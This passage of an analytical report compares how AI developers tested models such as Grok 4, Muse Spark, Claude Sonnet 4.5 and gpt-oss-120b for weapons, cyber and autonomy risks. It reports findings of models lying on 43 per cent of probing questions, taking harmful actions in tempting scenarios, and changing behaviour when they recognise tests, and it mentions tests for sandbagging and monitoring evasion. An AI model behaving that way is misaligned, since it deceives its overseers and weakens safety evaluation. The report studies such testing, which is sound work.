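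R1 is a poor substitute for these comparisons. DeepSeek caught up when there was little outside pressure, before the hacking incidents, the new benchmarks and the proposed export rules, and R1's Cybench score of 16.7 per cent suggests that it was also far less dangerous in this domain than GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's inaction could therefore be due to the lack of pressure, the weakness of the model or the company's own attitude.

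In 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot held back parameters or removed dangerous data without the kind of founders, funders and staff that connect Anthropic to the safety community, so a developer doesn't need such ties to take costly precautions. Either company could have hired a few safety researchers during the summer, and a small team might be enough to organise a partner programme or filter training data. But the company would probably have changed its mind before hiring them.

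Ties could still affect which dangers a developer looks for. Both companies acted on cyberattacks, which had made headlines and were a risk their own programming tests would almost certainly have revealed. Neither published a test for biological weapons, although SaferAI's findings and BioMysteryBench suggest that both had models close to the frontier in biology. Distance from the frontier can't explain why a developer tests for the danger where its models are further behind but not the one where they are closer. Better public tests for cyberattacks, government attention, or the secrecy around biological results might explain it. Or biological testing may depend more on having people in the company who worry about a danger before anything has gone wrong.

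## Comparing developers at equal capability

Between July 2025 and April 2026, xAI and Meta each released a model that scored about as high as the leaders' best and published a report on how it had tested the model for catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Anthropic released weaker models in the same period. These releases allow a comparison of strongly and weakly tied developers both near the frontier and far from it, though with only a handful of models.

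### Placing the cases

The table groups models by their developer's ties and by how many points their Epoch AI ECI score was behind the best available model's on release day. Models within 3 points count as near the frontier, and models more than 6 points behind count as far from it.

| | Near the frontier | Far from the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ties | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic, September 2025), 2.9 points behind | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, August 2025), 6.6 points; Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic, October 2025), 6.9 points |
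| Weak ties | Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025), level; Muse Spark (Meta, April 2026), 2.6 points | DeepSeek V3 (December 2024), 9.7 points; Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI, August 2025) and Mistral's models, placed by judgement |

Anthropic's founders were concerned about catastrophic risk before they started the company, so its placement is the most certain. The placements of OpenAI and Mistral follow the judgments of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who credited OpenAI with substantial safety research and found that Mistral's leaders played down the risks.

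It is unclear where xAI belongs. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. But Elon Musk, who heads the company, has publicly called AI an existential threat since 2014 and campaigned for stricter regulation, as Fortune notes. The company's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, also co-wrote at least three of the tests it ran on Grok 4, according to the references in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025).

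Meta's placement is doubtful for a similar reason. Summer Yue is the contact for the company's safety report on Muse Spark, and Nathaniel Li for its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. Both co-wrote WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and Yue wrote another safety test with Hendrycks. Meta had spent billions of dollars staffing and equipping the unit that built Muse Spark, according to Fortune (2026). If some of the people it hired were worried about catastrophic risk, Meta moved closer to the frontier and to the safety community at the same time.

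### Grok 4

According to Fortune, xAI promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments, but it released Grok 4 without a safety report. It last updated Grok 4's model card on 20 August 2025, six weeks after the release.

xAI removed the model's safeguards before testing it for dangerous capabilities. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments, Grok 4 scored between 60 and 71 per cent depending on the version, compared with 22 per cent for human experts. It also beat experts on BioLP-Bench. xAI named biology as its greatest concern and added filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. It ran no tests for nuclear or radiological weapons, arguing that governments restrict both the information and the materials.

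Grok 4 solved 43 per cent of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench. An outside tester, whom xAI does not name, found that it was still worse than a human professional at carrying out complete attacks.

The main omission was autonomy, as xAI published no test of whether Grok 4 could do AI research or work independently for long periods. It measured deception and found that the model contradicted its own beliefs on 43 per cent of questions designed to elicit lies. xAI reasons that an AI would need to hack systems and manipulate people to escape control, so its hacking and persuasion tests cover part of that danger.

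Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the Anthropic model closest to Grok 4 on the ECI, with 147.2 points against 147.4. Anthropic released it 12 weeks after Grok 4. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) covers weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and describes putting the model in extreme scenarios to see whether it would misbehave. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, also examined the model.

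Claude Opus 4 is closer in date to Grok 4. Anthropic released it seven weeks earlier, and it scores four points lower. Even so, the biological testing in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) went deeper than xAI's. Anthropic measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, had experts try to extract dangerous help, and tested whether the model could evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. xAI relied on question sets. Both companies tested for biological risk, but Anthropic learned more about what a person could do with the model's answers.

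The two companies nevertheless reached similar conclusions about biology. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help, and xAI added its filters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Developers with different ties became cautious at similar levels of capability, as the distance explanation predicts.

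### Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), posted the same day, announced a new safety framework with a section on loss of control, which the previous version lacked. The post summarised the tests on Muse Spark but gave no scores. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which runs to more than 150 pages, is dated 28 April. That may be the date of a revision, since the post already refers to the report in the present tense.

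Meta tested Muse Spark's knowledge of biology and chemistry, its ability to design DNA, and its help with practical steps in making and delivering weapons. The model scored high enough that Meta rated it as high risk in this area before safeguards. Meta then trained it to refuse dangerous requests and set up monitoring for persistent misuse. In one set of biological requests, Muse Spark refused 98 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75 per cent for GPT-5.4. This comparison somewhat favours Meta, because it tested its own finished product but reached its rivals' models through their programming interfaces, without the extra protections of their consumer apps.

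Meta's loss-of-control tests of Muse Spark covered AI research, deliberate underperformance on tests, and evasion of monitoring. Meta concluded that the model couldn't sustain the independent work needed to speed up AI development beyond people's ability to evaluate it. In the published results for scenarios designed to tempt a model into harmful actions, Muse Spark took harmful actions 48 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did.

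Several outside organisations helped test Meta's Muse Spark. Apollo Research found that the model recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta then found that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. The security company Irregular tested the model's hacking ability and published its own account, *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 single-skill tasks but completed none of ten longer attacks.

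OpenAI had tested GPT-5.4 on an earlier version of the same long attacks. GPT-5.4 was released five weeks before Muse Spark and scores one point higher on the ECI. At least in this instance, Meta, the weakly tied developer, was more open than OpenAI. Meta reports that Muse Spark had 20 attempts at each attack, and says that OpenAI did not disclose the number for GPT-5.4.

Meta also didn't test what Muse Spark could do if an attacker retrained it, because users can't download the parameters. It postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop new kinds of biological weapons, because outside programmers couldn't yet build on it. Both omissions depend on how Meta released the model rather than on the model's distance from the frontier.

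### The leaders' own weaker models

OpenAI and Anthropic have also released models well behind the frontier. If distance alone explained how much a developer tests, both companies would have tested these models much less than their best ones.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), dated the day of the release, reports that the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, was below the High threshold for biology, cyber and AI self-improvement. A developer following the threshold argument could have stopped there, but OpenAI went on to simulate an attacker with strong technical skills and a large computing budget. It retrained the model to comply with harmful requests, then trained one version further on biological data and another on hacking challenges.

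OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version reached the High threshold. On professional-level hacking challenges, the retrained version scored only 3 percentage points below o3, but no model completed any of OpenAI's five simulated network attacks. To measure the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI also compared the biology version with other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and found that the release would add little to what people could already download.

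Three outside parties reviewed the retraining method: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those six. In the other, METR asked for clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them. It had also limited the review to changes it could make within 14 working days, which reduced the reviewers' influence.

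Distance did reduce testing in one domain, self-improvement. OpenAI ran three tests on the ordinary model but didn't retrain it to maximise this ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the method, explains that the model wasn't close to the High threshold and that a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

Anthropic's treatment of Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the distance explanation better. The *System Card* (2025) for Haiku describes it as smaller than Anthropic's other recent models and "not a frontier model". Anthropic therefore aimed only to rule out the need for the stricter safeguards it applied to its strongest models. It used automated tests, mainly in biology and autonomy, and found that Haiku performed about as well as the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. It then released Haiku with the same lighter safeguards as that model. The card covers cyber evaluations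 and third-party assessments on a single page.

This lighter treatment is more surprising because Haiku's general capability score on the ECI is 143.1, almost the same as Opus 4's 143.4. Opus 4 had received human trials and expert testing five months earlier. Anthropic's ties can't explain the difference, since both models are its own. Anthropic may test most thoroughly when a model is its strongest so far, or a small model may match a larger one on general benchmarks while knowing less biology. Anthropic's automated tests support the second explanation, because they placed Haiku well below the level that would have required stricter safeguards.

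Neither case shows exactly what a strongly tied company would do if all its models were weak. OpenAI and Anthropic had already built their tests for stronger models, so running them again took little work. A small company with the same concerns but no tests of its own might do less. But Anthropic also had a reason to do less that a small company wouldn't have, because it could compare Haiku with a model it had already tested thoroughly.

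### Trailing models from weakly tied developers

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model intended for programming, in the same month that it updated Grok 4's card. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company tested it before release and followed the same approach as for Grok 4, because people could also use it as a general chat model. The card is dated 26 August, the week of the launch. xAI therefore reported on this lesser model more promptly than on its flagship.

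Distance from the frontier alone also does not explain the company's later cards well. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes testing "largely similar" to Grok 4's. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* adds two tests of how far the model can help with AI research, which the original card did not cover. xAI covered more dangers as its relative position worsened. Grok 4 had been level with the leaders, but a year later, in July 2026, Grok 4.5 was 5 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' index. However, xAI's models had become more capable in absolute terms, and a developer that follows fixed thresholds would test more for that reason.

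Mistral, which received an F for Risk Assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index, is the clearest Western example of a trailing developer that tests little. It has complained that the index doesn't suit its approach, but it hasn't claimed that its models are too weak to be dangerous. A company that sells models may be reluctant to say that, so Mistral's distance from the frontier may still have influenced its decision to test little.

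DeepSeek, which published no such tests with V3, also combines weak models with weak ties, so neither company's record can separate the two explanations.

### Scoring the cases

Each model below gets one point for every item that its developer's published record supports: a test of biological capability, a test of cyber capability, a test of autonomy or AI research, any use of outside testers, and a report on these tests by the day of release. "Brief" and "Unclear" can each count as zero or one, so models with those entries have a range of scores. Mistral is omitted because its F is a grade for the whole company.

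| Model | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy | Outside testers | Report by release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Near, strong ties** | | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| **Near, weak ties** | | | | | | |
| Grok 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| **Far, strong ties** | | | | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
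| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | Brief | Yes | Brief | Yes | 3–5 |
| **Far, weak ties** | | | | | | |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | 3–4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |

Near the frontier, the strongly tied developer scores 5 and the weakly tied ones average 3.5, a difference of 1.5 points. Far from the frontier, strongly tied developers average 4 to 5 and weakly tied ones average 1.5 to 2, a difference of 2 to 3.5 points.

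The effect of distance looks smaller. Developers with strong ties score at most one point lower for their weaker models. Those with weak ties score 1.5 to 2 points lower, but only because one group includes DeepSeek and the other includes Meta. xAI appears in both groups, and its weaker model scores at least as high as Grok 4.

Most of the difference near the frontier comes from the date of publication. Without the last column, Sonnet 4.5 scores 4, Grok 4 scores 3 and Muse Spark scores 4, which leaves Sonnet 4.5 half a point above the average of the other two. Strongly tied developers such as Google and OpenAI have sometimes published late too, and their models would lose the same point for a late report. In this small sample, the weakly tied developers that reached the frontier tested for the main dangers but published their results later.

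DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b allow a closer comparison far from the frontier, because both are open-weight models and their ECI scores are less than a point apart. gpt-oss-120b gets all five points, while R1 would have received none when DeepSeek released it. Based on distance alone, R1 would be expected to score higher, because it was 3 ECI points behind the best model at the time and gpt-oss-120b was more than 6 behind. Ties are one possible reason for the difference, but OpenAI also had far more experience of such tests, was subject to a different government and released its model seven months later.

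The developers in the rest of the table also differ in size, release strategy and the laws they face, and there are too few models to adjust for any of these differences.

### Other placements

The result near the frontier depends on classifying xAI and Meta as having weak ties. If Musk's warnings and Hendrycks' advice count as strong ties, Grok 4 joins Sonnet 4.5 in the strong-ties group, and the two average 4 points. Muse Spark, the only model left in the weak-ties group, also scores 4, so the difference disappears. Far from the frontier, the same change leaves only DeepSeek V3 with weak ties, and the difference grows to about 4 points or more.

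If Meta also counts as strongly tied, no weakly tied developer remains near the frontier to compare with the strongly tied ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could fill the gap, since it was 3 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' index. It would score 2 for its cyber tests and for reporting them before releasing the parameters, or 3 if Z.ai's security partners count as outside testers. Anthropic, xAI and Meta would average 4, so ties would appear to add one or two points. But the strongly tied models would be four to thirteen months older than GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026.

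Reclassifying the two American companies also means that their reports, which seemed to be the strongest evidence against the importance of ties, might be evidence for it. If Hendrycks influenced the choice of tests for Grok 4, the card no longer shows what a developer does without ties, and instead suggests that even a single adviser can matter. Meta's broad testing may similarly be partly due to Yue and her colleagues.

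### Domain scores instead of the ECI

Muse Spark and Opus 4.6 have almost equal ECI scores but very different cyber scores. Most of the scores below appear in Meta's report, which takes some of the rivals' cyber results from their own system cards. All scores except the ECI are percentages. A dash means the report has no score.

| Test | Muse Spark | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI (general capability) | 155.1 | 155.3 | 156.1 |
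| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7 | – | 49.5 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 87.3 | – | 77.5 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 65.4 | 93.0 | – |
| CyberGym (software flaws) | 43.5 | 66.6 | – |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks) | 0 | – | 11.0 |
| AIRS-Bench (AI research) | 64.8 | 74.1 | 74.3 |

A difference in method doesn't explain the gap on CyberGym. When Meta ran Opus 4.6 with its own tools, it scored 72 per cent, higher than in Anthropic's tests. Muse Spark's score was close to the 41 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is 7 points lower on the ECI.

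Muse Spark is near the frontier in biology and far from it in cyber. Meta tested both thoroughly, using several hundred hacking challenges and an outside company for cyber alone. This counts against the idea that weakly tied developers test only where their models are strong. It also shows why a model's overall distance from the frontier is a poor reason to skip a domain, because Meta could establish that Muse Spark was weak at hacking only by testing it. Distance did affect Meta's risk ratings, which were high for biology before safeguards and moderate or lower for cyber.

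### Unpublished tests and depth

Grok 4 would have scored 0 on its release day and 3 by late August, whether or not xAI had run any new tests in between. If DeepSeek had privately tested V3 for biological and cyber risks, its true score would be 2, and the difference between strongly and weakly tied developers far from the frontier would fall to between 1 and 2.5 points. Strongly tied developers also keep some information private, such as OpenAI's thresholds, but they already have most of the available points, so hidden tests can add very little to their totals.

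The five items also don't capture differences in depth, and these don't all favour developers with strong ties. Opus 4's human trials would earn the same single point for biology as Grok 4's question sets, which makes xAI look closer to Anthropic than it was. But Haiku's automated tests earn that point too, and Meta's testing of Muse Spark was broader. Meta also tests some models less than others. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a variant of Muse Spark, for which Meta ran only the tests most relevant to the new version and relied on the earlier report for the rest. Meta, a weakly tied developer, had therefore adopted much the same practice as Anthropic, testing a new flagship thoroughly and running lighter tests on a model that it could compare with something already tested.
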